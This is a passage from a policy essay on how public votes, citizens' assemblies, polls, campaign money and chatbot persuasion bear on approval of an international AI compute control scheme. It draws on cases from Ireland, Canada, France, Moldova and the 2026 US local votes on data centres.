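Once the researchers controlled for other factors, trust in the assembly made no difference to how people voted. If voters had been deferring to the members, those who trusted the assembly most should have been the most likely to follow its verdict. The result is more consistent with the assembly informing voters than with voters relying on its judgement.

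There is some further evidence that assemblies inform voters. Suiter and Reidy (2019), in *Does deliberation Help deliver informed electorates*, compared three Irish referendums and found that votes matched voters' own values more closely when an assembly had come first. Suiter (2018), in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums*, reports that close to 90% of voters felt they fully understood the marriage and abortion questions, against 47% in an earlier referendum on children's rights. This comparison is rough, because the 47% covers only people who voted no and because it is easier to know what you think about abortion than about the legal status of children. An experiment by Suiter, Muradova and colleagues, in *Scaling up Deliberation*, avoids these problems by changing only what people read. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on removing blasphemy from the constitution, they showed some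 people information about the Convention's findings on the subject, and their knowledge improved.

The Irish assemblies may have influenced politicians most. Elkink and colleagues argue that the Convention's large majority pushed Kenny into supporting same-sex marriage, and that because all the parties took part, it was harder for any of them to exploit the issue later. The abortion assembly similarly showed nervous legislators that ordinary people could discuss the subject calmly and choose a liberal law. In both cases the public was already more liberal than the government, and the assembly helped move the government towards the public's view.

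### The defeats of March 2024

In 2021 another assembly of 99 citizens, this time on gender equality, recommended changes to the constitution's articles on the family. One says a woman's life within the home supports the common good. The government put two amendments to voters on 8 March 2024, and their wording differed from what the assembly had asked for.

| | What the assembly recommended | What the government put to voters |
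|---|---|---|
| Family | Protect family life without limiting protection to married couples | Recognise families founded on marriage or on "other durable relationships" |
| Care | Replace the clause on women in the home with a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care, at home and in the wider community | Delete the clause, and have the state "strive" to support care that family members give one another |

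Irish voters rejected the family amendment by 67.7% to 32.3% and the care amendment by 73.9% to 26.1%, on a turnout of 44%. *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family* (McMorrow, 2024) reports that the no vote on the care amendment was the highest in any Irish referendum.

Many supporters of the assembly blame the weaker wording. Free Legal Advice Centres, a human rights group that might have been expected to support reform, opposed the care amendment. In *Post referendum reflections*, the political scientist Michael Gallagher (2024) observed that many advocates of a yes vote "virtually held their noses" and said the text wasn't what they wanted. All the passion seemed to be on the no side.

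Ireland's electoral commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin (2025), asked 3,557 voters at 185 polling stations why they had voted as they did. Their answers alone cannot show whether the assembly's verdict persuaded them, because someone who complains about the wording may have wanted a stronger duty on the state or no new duty at all. The official results allow a rougher test, because the government changed the assembly's recommendation on care much more than the one on the family.

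Gallagher found that support for the two amendments rose and fell together from place to place, with a correlation of 0.96, and thought it unlikely that many people had voted no on family and yes on care. If nobody did, about 26% of voters supported both amendments, 68% opposed both, and 6% supported only the family one. Even if the assembly's stronger wording had won over all of that 6%, the care amendment would still have lost by about two to one.

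So the dilution probably lost some votes but does not explain the defeat, unless it also turned people against the family amendment. That is possible, because a campaign whose supporters are embarrassed by one proposal may do badly on both. The government had also left "durable relationships" for the courts to define and, unlike in 2018, published no draft law to show voters how the new words might affect matters such as inheritance or immigration.

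### Canada: near-unanimous assemblies, unconvinced voters

The Irish assemblies dealt mostly with moral questions on which people already had opinions. Two Canadian provinces held assemblies on a technical subject, the voting system, so their experience is a better guide to how the public might respond to an assembly on AI chips.

The strongest real-world example of voters taking a cue from a citizens' assembly comes from British Columbia. The assembly's 160 members, chosen by lot, spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems, then voted 146 to 7 for a form of proportional representation in which voters rank candidates. In the referendum of 17 May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the proposal, and it won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because the government had required 60%. Fred Cutler and other political scientists who surveyed voters found that people who had learned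 about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal, even if they knew little about the proposal itself.

The effect did not last. In 2009 the province held a second vote on the same system, and 39.1% supported it. The assembly had ended more than four years earlier, and voters had since heard much more from opponents.

Ontario's assembly of 103 citizens voted 94 to 8 to replace the province's voting system with a proportional one. In the referendum on 10 October 2007, 36.9% of voters supported the proposal. Most of the public had paid little attention, the main parties did not campaign for the proposal, and large newspapers opposed it.

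In both provinces more than nine in ten members supported the proposal, a much larger majority than the Irish members gave to marriage or abortion. Studying the subject together brought the members close to agreement, but it also moved their views far from those of people who had not studied it. This is the problem Lafont worries about, and it would also apply to an assembly that spent months studying cryptographic licences and concluded that they should require five signatures out of seven.

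### France: "without filter"

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate is an example of a government promising too much. President Emmanuel Macron set it up after the yellow vest protests over fuel taxes. Its 150 members had to find fair ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them directly into regulations.

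The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron rejected three at once, including a tax on dividends and a lower motorway speed limit that polls suggested about three quarters of the French opposed. He accepted the other 146, but ministries and parliament then changed many of them.

The number of proposals the government adopted depends on the counting method. Germann and colleagues cite an analysis by the political scientist Dimitri Courant, who found that the government had rejected 53% of the 149 proposals and modified or watered down another 37%. That leaves about 15 adopted as the members wrote them, or about 70 including the modified ones. The government's own total was much higher because it included measures it had adopted in part or was still working on. In February 2021 the members met again to grade the response, and gave it an average of 2.5 out of 10 for whether it would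 reach the emissions target fairly.

Macron had also promised a referendum on adding the climate to the constitution. Both houses of parliament first had to agree on the same text, and the Senate would not accept wording that said France "guarantees" the protection of the environment. The government dropped the plan in July 2021, so the French public never voted on anything the convention proposed.

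### Experiments on advice that governments ignore

Germann and colleagues tested whether a citizens' assembly makes people more willing to accept a decision they dislike, using a sample of 1,309 Irish adults in the winter of 2020–21. Participants said whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, then read an invented account of how the country had decided. The decision always went against them. Some read that parliament had made the decision, and others that voters had made it in a referendum. Two thirds of participants also read that a citizens' assembly had given advice first, which parliament or the voters had either followed or overruled.

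Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, ran a similar experiment with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Participants read that an assembly of 50 citizens had recommended two ways to spend €10 million on transport, and that the government had adopted both, one or neither. A comparison group read that the government had decided without an assembly. The table shows how much an assembly changed people's willingness to accept the decision, compared with having none. The Irish figures combine decisions by parliament and by referendum, while in the Flemish experiment the government always decided.

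| What happened to the assembly's advice | Ireland (scale of 0 to 10) | Flanders (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| Not followed | +0.14, which could be chance | −0.53 |

In the Irish experiment, people who disagreed with the assembly still became more willing to accept the result when the government followed its advice. A compute control scheme would need the same effect. The increase was mainly among people with little trust in politicians. A referendum had about twice the effect, raising acceptance by 1.17 points. Parliament acting alone scored 5.5 out of 10, a referendum 6.8, and a referendum that followed an assembly's advice 7.1.

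The two experiments found different reactions when an assembly's advice was ignored. Irish participants did not mind much, but Flemish participants accepted the decision less than if no assembly had been consulted, and also trusted their government less. Perhaps the Irish were used to governments that follow only some of an assembly's advice. The assembly had also agreed with every Irish participant in that group, which may have been some comfort when the decision went against them. The Flemish sample came from a volunteer panel with too many men, older people and graduates, and neither result is a firm guide to other countries.

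In Flanders, adopting half of an assembly's advice also seems to have reduced support, by between 0.15 and 0.32 points depending on the measure, though Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this finding as exploratory. Partial adoption is also the most common outcome. They cite OECD figures on 55 assemblies and similar bodies, in which governments carried out all the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in 50% and none in 10%. If the Flemish effects held everywhere, the gains and losses in acceptance would nearly cancel, with an average effect between −0.03 and +0.05 points. A government that cannot tell in advance whether it will follow an assembly's advice therefore has little acceptance to gain by asking for it.

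### Which conditions a compute control scheme would meet

An assembly's endorsement seems to carry over to the public best when the public already leans the same way and the assembly gives a hesitant government the confidence to act. In the United States, a compute control scheme would have that public support, at least on the broad question of whether AI should slow down, because clear majorities tell pollsters that it is moving too fast. An American assembly that recommended limits on the largest training runs might therefore give Congress the confidence to act, as the Irish assemblies did for their parliament.

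The choice of keyholders and their power to reset the threshold are much more like Canada's voting systems. Few people have an opinion on them, and members who studied them would probably end up with views far from everyone else's. An assembly would have to persuade the public, and it could do that only if people knew it existed. British Columbia came close to approving a new voting system when most supporters had at least heard of the assembly, but it lost that advantage within four years. A government that wanted to use an assembly's endorsement in a referendum should therefore hold the vote soon after the report and publish the treaty and the implementing law with it.

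An assembly's advice would be hardest to keep intact in a scheme agreed between countries, because each government would have to bargain over the text with others, and each might have its own assembly with different recommendations. Most governments would end up adopting only part of the advice, which made matters slightly worse in Flanders. A single global assembly would avoid this conflict, but many people might not see its members as people like themselves. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders support an assembly and its conclusions when they see the members that way. An assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to the world's population would have about 40 Americans, and roughly an even chance of including nobody from Ireland.

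In experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, Bächtiger's *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* found that citizens were very reluctant to give assemblies binding power, and would consider it only if the assemblies had many members or decided by large majorities.

National assemblies would have a better chance if governments asked them only about matters each country can settle for itself. An Irish assembly could decide how Ireland should appoint its keyholder, how long that person should serve, and when they must explain a refusal to parliament. The government could keep a promise to adopt the answers in full, because no other country would need to agree.

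## How Americans voted on data centres in 2026

No electorate has voted on a compute control scheme, but American towns and counties voted almost fifty times on data centres in 2026, and most of these votes were binding. They show how people vote when AI computing power is on the ballot, though the question was usually whether to allow a very large building nearby.

### Port Washington and Monterey Park

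Vantage Data Centers is developing a $15 billion AI campus with OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, a small city on Lake Michigan north of Milwaukee. The city had set up a tax increment district for the project, which lets it spend the extra property tax from new development on infrastructure or on incentives for the developer. Residents who objected collected signatures for an ordinance requiring the city to ask voters before creating any such district with a base value or project costs above $10 million. In April, 2,710 people voted for the ordinance and 1,371 against, or 66% in favour, according to *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, a list kept by the election-tracking organisation Ballotpedia.

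The Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin town becomes first to restrict data centers as pushback grows nationwide* (2026) overstates the result. The ordinance doesn't ban building, and companies that don't seek tax help don't need a vote. It also covers housing and factories, and it came too late to affect the data centre campus that prompted it. In September a judge dismissed a separate lawsuit against that campus's incentives, according to Schulz's *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy* (2026).

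In June, about 88% of voters in Monterey Park, a city in Los Angeles County, supported Measure NDC, which changed the city's land-use plan to prohibit data centres. Only another public vote can lift the ban, so it may last as long as Denmark's exemptions from European treaties did.

The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce and several other business groups had sued Port Washington in January to stop the vote, arguing that the ordinance would do irreparable harm to employers and taxpayers. The city told the court that it had doubts about the ordinance's legality. Judge Adam Gerol refused in February to keep the question off the ballot, and he dismissed the case on 19 October (Schulz 2026, *Judge Dismisses Suit Opposing Port Washington Residents New Power*). The association says Wisconsin already has a well-established process for these districts, with public hearings and a review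 board, and it wants higher courts to review the ruling. A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, had to raise thousands of dollars to defend the ordinance.

The residents had some reason to distrust the city's usual process. In December a judge found that Port Washington had failed to respond properly to a request for records about the campus, and awarded damages to the neighbour who had sued (Gaul 2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*).

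### Which towns got a vote

Opponents of a data centre usually had to force a vote, and officials often resisted. Trenton's city council refused to certify a proposed ban although five residents had collected more than twice the signatures required, and the Supreme Court of Ohio overruled the council (Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*). The court also ordered the village of Ashville to send a referendum petition to the elections board, after the village's fiscal officer had refused to (Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*).

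Petitioners in other states failed to get a vote. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's tax breaks for a data centre were not open to a referendum. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out the legal descriptions of the land. In Mason, Michigan, residents wanted a vote on an ordinance that they thought regulated data centres too weakly. The council repealed it instead, and the mayor said councillors could pass it again at their next meeting.

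### The votes of 3 November

Ballotpedia counted 41 local contests on data centres on the day of the midterm elections. Voters favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). A yes vote did not mean the same thing in every contest.

| What a yes vote meant | Contests | Yes won | No won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting or opposing data centres | 28 | 27 | 1 |
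| Allowing or supporting data centres | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The 27 successful measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. The 13 defeated measures included four proposals to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio, and the Ashville agreement that the state's Supreme Court had sent towards the ballot.

A habit of voting no when unsure cannot explain this result, because it would have defeated the 28 restrictive measures too. But a dislike of change could still explain much of it. A ban changes the law but leaves the town looking as it did, so a voter who wanted things to stay the same had a reason to vote for a ban and against a rezoning. The same voter might support a compute control scheme because it could hold off dangerous AI, or oppose it because it would create a powerful new body.

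The 40 victories are also weaker evidence than they look. Of the 41 contests Ballotpedia lists, 21 were in Ohio, and the four in Wilmington were part of one dispute. Nine of the 41 measures had no legal force. More importantly, the places that voted were not a random sample of the country's more than 19,000 cities, towns and villages. They were mostly places where a developer had a plan and enough residents were angry about it to organise. A town that welcomed its data centre, or had never been offered one, had little reason to hold a vote. All the measures that voters had decided by mid-November were local. A proposed ban across Ohio on data centres drawing more than 25 megawatts needed 413,487 signatures by 1 July.

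### Harwood and Clarksville

The exception on 3 November was Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected a new review process for large developments by 325 votes to 105. The measure would have required an independent professional review, a public hearing and written findings backed by substantial evidence before the city approved a project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar centre that Applied Digital was already developing there. The mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to people treating the result as a vote on data centres.

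Of all the measures, Harwood's looks the most like expert regulation. I think its three-to-one defeat is only weak evidence against public support for a compute agency, because there were just 430 votes in one town and the measure covered every large industrial project. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) also reports that the measure's supporters blamed a campaign against it.

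On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two measures allowing up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre belonging to the company Serverfarm (Platt 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Such bonds let a city finance a project and lease it to the company, and Serverfarm would make agreed payments in place of taxes. One measure covered $50 billion, mainly for equipment, and the other covered $5 billion for land. The council had passed both in July, and residents forced the votes with 425 signatures for each.

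Clarksville residents had the same complaints as people elsewhere. Arkansas Advocate found in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (2026) that some residents felt blindsided, worried about utility costs, and wondered whether the city was giving away too much. Others hoped for good jobs and more money for schools, roads and police. Construction had already begun, and McCauley points out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026) that the ballot was about financing and did not directly decide whether the centre would be built. A no vote might therefore have cost the town its agreed payments without restoring the land.

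McCauley's count to 13 November was 46 measures decided in favour of limits and one against, so Clarksville makes it 46 of 49. Two more votes follow in December. On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, decides on a 180-day moratorium on new or expanded data centres of at least 2,500 square feet. The town's board lowered that threshold in November from the original draft's 25,000. Hollis voters can at least see the lower number before they vote, but keyholders with power over a compute threshold could make the same cut after a vote. On 15 December, Mandan, North Dakota, votes on whether to ban data centres that would draw 25 megawatts or more, in response to a plan by the developer Stark Power.

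### A vote on buildings

The stated objections were overwhelmingly local. In Harwood they included noise, water, air quality, electricity bills and traffic. In Port Washington the argument was about public money. Hardly any of these objections would apply to a data centre in a distant desert that paid its own power costs, however dangerous the models it trained.

Some voters probably had AI itself in mind, since it was in the news all year and a data centre was the only part of it they could vote on. The ballots don't show which voters these were and which were worried about their water. But several of the measures apply to any large development, including ones without computers, which suggests they were not aimed specifically at AI.

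### Voters as standing approvers

Two of the November measures require public votes on future developments. Bonatesta reports that Grove City, Ohio, must now hold a citywide vote on any development that would cover over 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power or need over half a million gallons of water a day. Geniusz (2026) reports in *Grove City approves Issue 28 to force votes on developments* that supporters designed the rule to keep data centres out. Before the vote, she reported in *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent development of large scale data centers* that opponents warned it could also hold back other growth. Janesville, Wisconsin, chose a narrower rule that requires voter approval for any project costing more than $450 million at a former General Motors plant.

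Voters in both cities now have a lasting power to refuse, which makes them look a little like keyholders, though the powers differ in almost every practical respect.

| | Voters in Grove City | The seven keyholders |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the decision | Land, electricity or water use | The number of operations in a training run |
| What they approve | A development, before anyone builds it | Each very large run, before it starts |
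| After a refusal | The developer can try another town | The run cannot start on any chip in the scheme |

Grove City's 20-megawatt threshold for a vote matches poorly with the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so a data centre just under the threshold could hold around 14,000 of them. At full capacity, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the treaty bans training, in about 20 hours. A site too small to require a vote could therefore exceed MIRI's limit, and a car factory that trains no AI could require a vote.

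A town's refusal also moves a data centre elsewhere more often than it prevents one. If nine towns in ten would refuse, and each decided independently, a developer that approached 30 towns would still have a 96% chance of finding at least one that agreed. Enough refusals would raise costs and slow construction, which some campaigners would count as success, but nobody would be choosing which models to hold back. Once a town had agreed, its voters would have no say over what the owner ran on the chips.

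Port Washington, Grove City and Janesville all gave voters the power to decide. Under a compute control scheme, voters would instead hand decisions to seven people they don't know. Voting on every run would be impractical, since 20 very large runs a year would mean a national ballot every 18 days. Still, people who have just won the right to decide for themselves may be reluctant to give up a bigger decision.

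### What polls add

Pollsters can ask about AI itself, separately from data centres' water use and noise, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. The two 64% findings, from AP-NORC and the Future of Life Institute, concern speed and safety conditions, and do not cover who should enforce a limit.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About eight in ten chose the rules and about one in ten chose speed. This is strong support for regulation, though "rules" could mean anything from privacy notices to locks on chips.

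The most direct question about a body to control AI dates from 2024, when the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefed registered voters with arguments on both sides before asking for their opinions. Roughly three quarters favoured a new federal agency for AI, and about as many wanted the United States to work towards an international agency that could set and enforce standards for large AI projects. Majorities of both parties supported both proposals. Respondents had heard the case against these agencies, but they were judging a general idea, with no specific agency named and no example of one overruling their own government.

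People trust a regulator less once it is named. When the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Americans were split on their own country, with 44% trusting it and 47% not. MIRI's later proposal would give sole control of its council to the United States and China, the two least trusted of the three.

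In the Swiss survey before the Lausanne assembly, only 7% gave international organisations the main responsibility for governing AI, which seems to contradict the Maryland result. Wording may explain most of the difference, because the Swiss had to choose one body, while the Americans could support an international agency and still expect their own government to make the final decisions. To rule out that combination, a poll could include the question of whether a training run that the American government wants should be stopped if three keyholders from other countries refuse to sign. None of these polls included a question like this.

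## Who can capture each route

Polls measure public opinion before anyone has spent money to change it. A compute control scheme would matter a great deal to a few organisations and only slightly to most voters, so those organisations would have much more reason to try to influence the decision. Developers near the compute threshold would want it raised, or might prefer rules that established firms can afford to follow and newcomers cannot. A foreign government might want a rival country to join the scheme while it stays out. The government that proposed the scheme would want it approved. These groups could intervene at different points depending on the route to approval.

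### Buying a law in California

In 2019 California passed a law that would have made many drivers for app-based companies employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and two other companies responded by writing their own law, which kept drivers as independent contractors with limited benefits, and putting it on the November 2020 ballot as Proposition 22. According to Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020), supporters raised $202.9 million and opponents $19.7 million. About 58% of voters said yes.

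The companies lost in the legislature, then won at the ballot with a measure that legislators can amend only with seven eighths of the votes in each house. KQED's *Prop. 22 Explained* warned before the vote that the measure would be nearly impossible to change. An AI company that disliked a California licensing law could try the same thing, although it could not use a state ballot to escape a federal law that implemented a treaty.

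Spending ten times as much as the other side doesn't prove that the money decided the result. In the 1988 contest over Californian car insurance, insurers outspent everyone and voters still rejected their proposals. In a 1999 book on ballot measures in several states, Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups were much better at blocking measures than at passing them. Thomas Stratmann, and separately John de Figueiredo and two colleagues, later found that money helps supporters about as much as opponents. They argued that earlier studies had missed this because campaigns spend most when they expect a hard fight, which makes heavy spending look useless. Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton avoided that problem in a 2008 field experiment in Oregon by randomly choosing which precincts received one advocacy group's voting guide, and the guide changed how people voted.

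This research suggests that money can change a ballot result, particularly on a subject most voters haven't thought about, but that a big budget doesn't guarantee a win. Opponents of a compute control scheme would have an easier job than its supporters, since they would only need to create doubt.

The US Supreme Court has largely ruled out the obvious safeguard, a limit on spending. It decided in 1978 that companies may spend money on ballot measures, and in 1981 it struck down a city's cap on contributions to ballot campaigns. Britain does limit spending, and in the 2016 EU referendum each of the two official campaigns could spend up to £7 million. Vote Leave went over by about £450,000, and the Electoral Commission fined it only £61,000, two years after the vote. The limit probably kept the two sides' spending closer than it was in California, but the fine came too late to affect the result.

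Britain also has independent checks on wording. The government's draft question for the 2016 referendum asked whether the country should remain in the European Union, yes or no. The Electoral Commission tested it, worried that it might favour remaining, and recommended offering "remain" and "leave" as equal options. The government agreed. Nobody can know whether the change affected the result, but it removed one possible complaint from the losing side.

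### Moldova's paid voters

On 20 October 2024 Moldovans voted on whether to write the goal of joining the EU into their constitution. About 50.4% voted in favour, a lead of roughly 10,600 votes. President Maia Sandu said that criminal groups had aimed to buy 300,000 votes and that state institutions had documented 150,000 people being paid, according to Euronews (2024).

Sandu was campaigning for a yes, so her figure deserves some caution. If all 150,000 voted no and would otherwise have stayed at home, the yes share without them would have been 56%. If many took the money but voted as they had already intended, the effect was much smaller. ODIHR's final report, *Republic of Moldova Presidential Election and Constitutional Referendum* (2025), confirms illicit payments and disinformation. ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of a European security organisation, reports that Moldovan authorities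 traced most of the interference to Russia and pro-Russian political forces.

The same observers also criticised the government's side. Sandu had called for the referendum, and parliament scheduled it for the day she stood for re-election, which critics across the political spectrum thought would help her. No rule required public authorities to stay neutral or to give voters balanced information. Only political parties could register to campaign, which shut out citizens' groups, and 13 participants registered for yes and two for no. The official advantage therefore worked against the foreign money.

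Judges also influenced Moldova's referendum. The constitution requires a majority of all registered voters for changes that affect the country's sovereignty. ConstitutionNet's *Anchoring European Integration in Moldova’s Constitution* explains that the Constitutional Court decided the EU amendments were not such a change. With about 3.3 million people on the register, the stricter rule would have required more than twice the yes votes that supporters won. After the vote, the court also had to decide what a majority meant. The electoral code referred to voters who took part, and the court counted only valid votes. The lead was so small that if spoiled ballots had counted toward the total, about 10,600 of them would have been enough to change the result. A compute treaty should settle questions like these before the campaign starts.

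Moldova had recently tightened its campaign finance law, and its election commission issued warnings and ordered parties to hand over unlawful funds. But the commission was severely understaffed, and more investigators would probably have helped more than more rules. It published its findings on campaign accounts two weeks after the accounts themselves, so voters did not have all the findings before polling day. The law also had no adequate way to deal with parties that campaigned without registering.

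### When the campaigner is a chatbot

Uber campaigned for Proposition 22 partly through its own app. AI companies have a much better channel, because voters may ask the companies' chatbots what a compute control scheme would do.

Two large studies in 2025 measured how far a chatbot can move political opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people discussed elections in the United States, Canada and Poland with chatbots that supported one candidate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team that included several of the same British researchers, compared AI's persuasiveness with that of skilled people.

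| Experiment | Participants | What researchers compared | Difference on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | Chatbots for Harris and for Trump | 2.9 |
| Canadian election, 2025 | 1,530 | Chatbots for the two main leaders | About 10 |
| Massachusetts ballot measure, 2024 | 193 people without strong views | Chatbots for yes and for no | 22.7 |
| British political issues, 2025 | 76,977 in all | A chatbot told to use facts and evidence, and no persuasive chat | 10.6 |
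| British policy issues, 2026 | 6,923 in all | AI and elite debaters | 4.6 in AI's favour |

The Massachusetts measure, on legalising psychedelic drugs, is the closest of these to a vote on an unfamiliar institution. Lin and colleagues sorted 501 people by their initial support. Among strong opponents, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for yes ended up 14.8 points more favourable than those who talked to a control chatbot. Strong supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing for no moved 5.6 points against. The 22.7-point difference in the middle group compares people who talked to a chatbot arguing for yes with people who talked to one arguing for no, so neither side gained that much alone. The groups were small, but the effects were far larger than in the presidential race, perhaps because people there could rely on their party and already knew a lot about Trump.

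Some of the effect lasts. In the American presidential experiment, slightly more than a third of the initial change remained over a month later, or about a quarter if everyone who dropped out had returned to their old opinion. In a direct comparison of the two groups at that point, the difference in candidate preference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers did not follow up the ballot measure. In the British study, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

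Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, say a realistic estimate of political advertising's effect on vote choice is under one percentage point. They also note that the chatbot studies were controlled experiments, whereas real voters can ignore a chatbot or hear the other side. If a campaign's chatbot reached one voter in ten, shifted each by ten points, and 36% of the shift survived until polling day, the average voter would move by 0.36 points. That would have been enough to erase the yes side's majority in Moldova, which was 0.35 points above half, but very few national votes are that close. The 0.36-point figure is also probably too high, because it treats a point on an opinion scale as a point of vote share and assumes that opponents have no chatbot.

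Some evidence suggests that AI has no special advantage in persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, a 2025 paper, a chatbot did no better than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. An advert also reaches people who would never start a conversation with a chatbot. But the 2026 experiments tested AI against strong opponents. The debaters included four world champions, who chose their own topics, had paid time to prepare and could win £1,000 bonuses. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, against 24% to 34% of those who talked to various kinds of human persuader. AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers.

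The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI answered almost at once with 294. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The earlier British study found that messages with more factual claims were more persuasive, while personal details about the user added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

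This suggests limiting how fast and how much a campaign's chatbot may write, as a safeguard. Such a limit worked in the experiment, but regulators would struggle to enforce it in private chats. Labels are easier to require but seem to have little effect. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that telling Americans that AI had written a policy message did not make it less persuasive.

Compute thresholds would not solve the problem either. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most convincing replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. They estimate that training Llama took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. Anyone could therefore use a persuasive model during the campaign over the treaty and after the treaty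 passed.

### Campaign money and Congress

Companies that want to influence a treaty vote already know that senators will decide it. AI super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. That is well under half of what supporters of Proposition 22 raised for that single state ballot measure.

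The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists the group's main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards. Company money would therefore probably go to both sides of a dispute over a compute control scheme.

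The networks' record at elections is poor. Stan reports that their biggest fight was a June primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a Democrat who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network can easily claim that the result endorsed its policy. In November, the industry's largest spending on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

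*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. The side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of them, though most of the losing money was the crypto industry's $64 million in Ohio. The AI networks grew cautious after the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

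The money may still have bought something despite those losses. Most of the general election spending went to safe seats, which White calls backing the winners, a way to buy or reward loyalty from people who were going to be in Congress anyway. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donors get better access to Congress in an experiment published in 2016. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members. Offices that were told the visitors were campaign donors, rather than just local constituents, gave them a meeting with a member of Congress or a senior aide three to four times as often.

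Meeting senators does not guarantee their votes. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 American policy issues for a 2009 book and found that the side with more resources did not reliably win, largely because most proposals for change failed whoever opposed them. That tendency would favour companies that oppose a compute treaty, and they would need only 34 senators to block it.

The main American safeguard, disclosure, has gaps. Super PACs must name their donors, but the nonprofits attached to both networks need not. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action because the company announced it, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, though this may still allow campaigning for or against a bill. When voters know who is paying, it can hurt the candidate, as Graham's nickname suggests.

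### What a treaty loses on the way to ratification

An interested company can get the right exception to a treaty instead of defeating it. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, the standard safeguard against members choosing which parts to accept. Congress still wrote the president's right to refuse inspections into American law.

American chemical manufacturers lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it regulated them, partly because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. AI developers might likewise support a treaty that gave members easier access to chips, while asking for terms that suited them.

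Those terms could look harmless. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and a senator adds a condition that inspectors must count each stage of training separately, to protect small research projects. A developer could then run ten stages of 9 × 10²³ FLOP on the same model. No stage would break the limit, but together they would use nine times as much computation as the treaty allows. Few senators would notice, and the public would have no vote on it. Requiring other members to review a country's domestic law before its membership starts might be a better safeguard than a ban on reservations. This would slow ratification, and the strongest states would be the least willing to accept it.

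An ordinary law is open to the same amendments, and companies can apply more pressure later by commenting on the new agency's draft rules, which most citizens never do. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee studied routine American federal rules in 2006 and found that agencies tended to change them in the direction that business commenters wanted. They could detect this pattern because American agencies generally publish every comment, but publishing the comments had not prevented it.

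### Who writes the assembly's question

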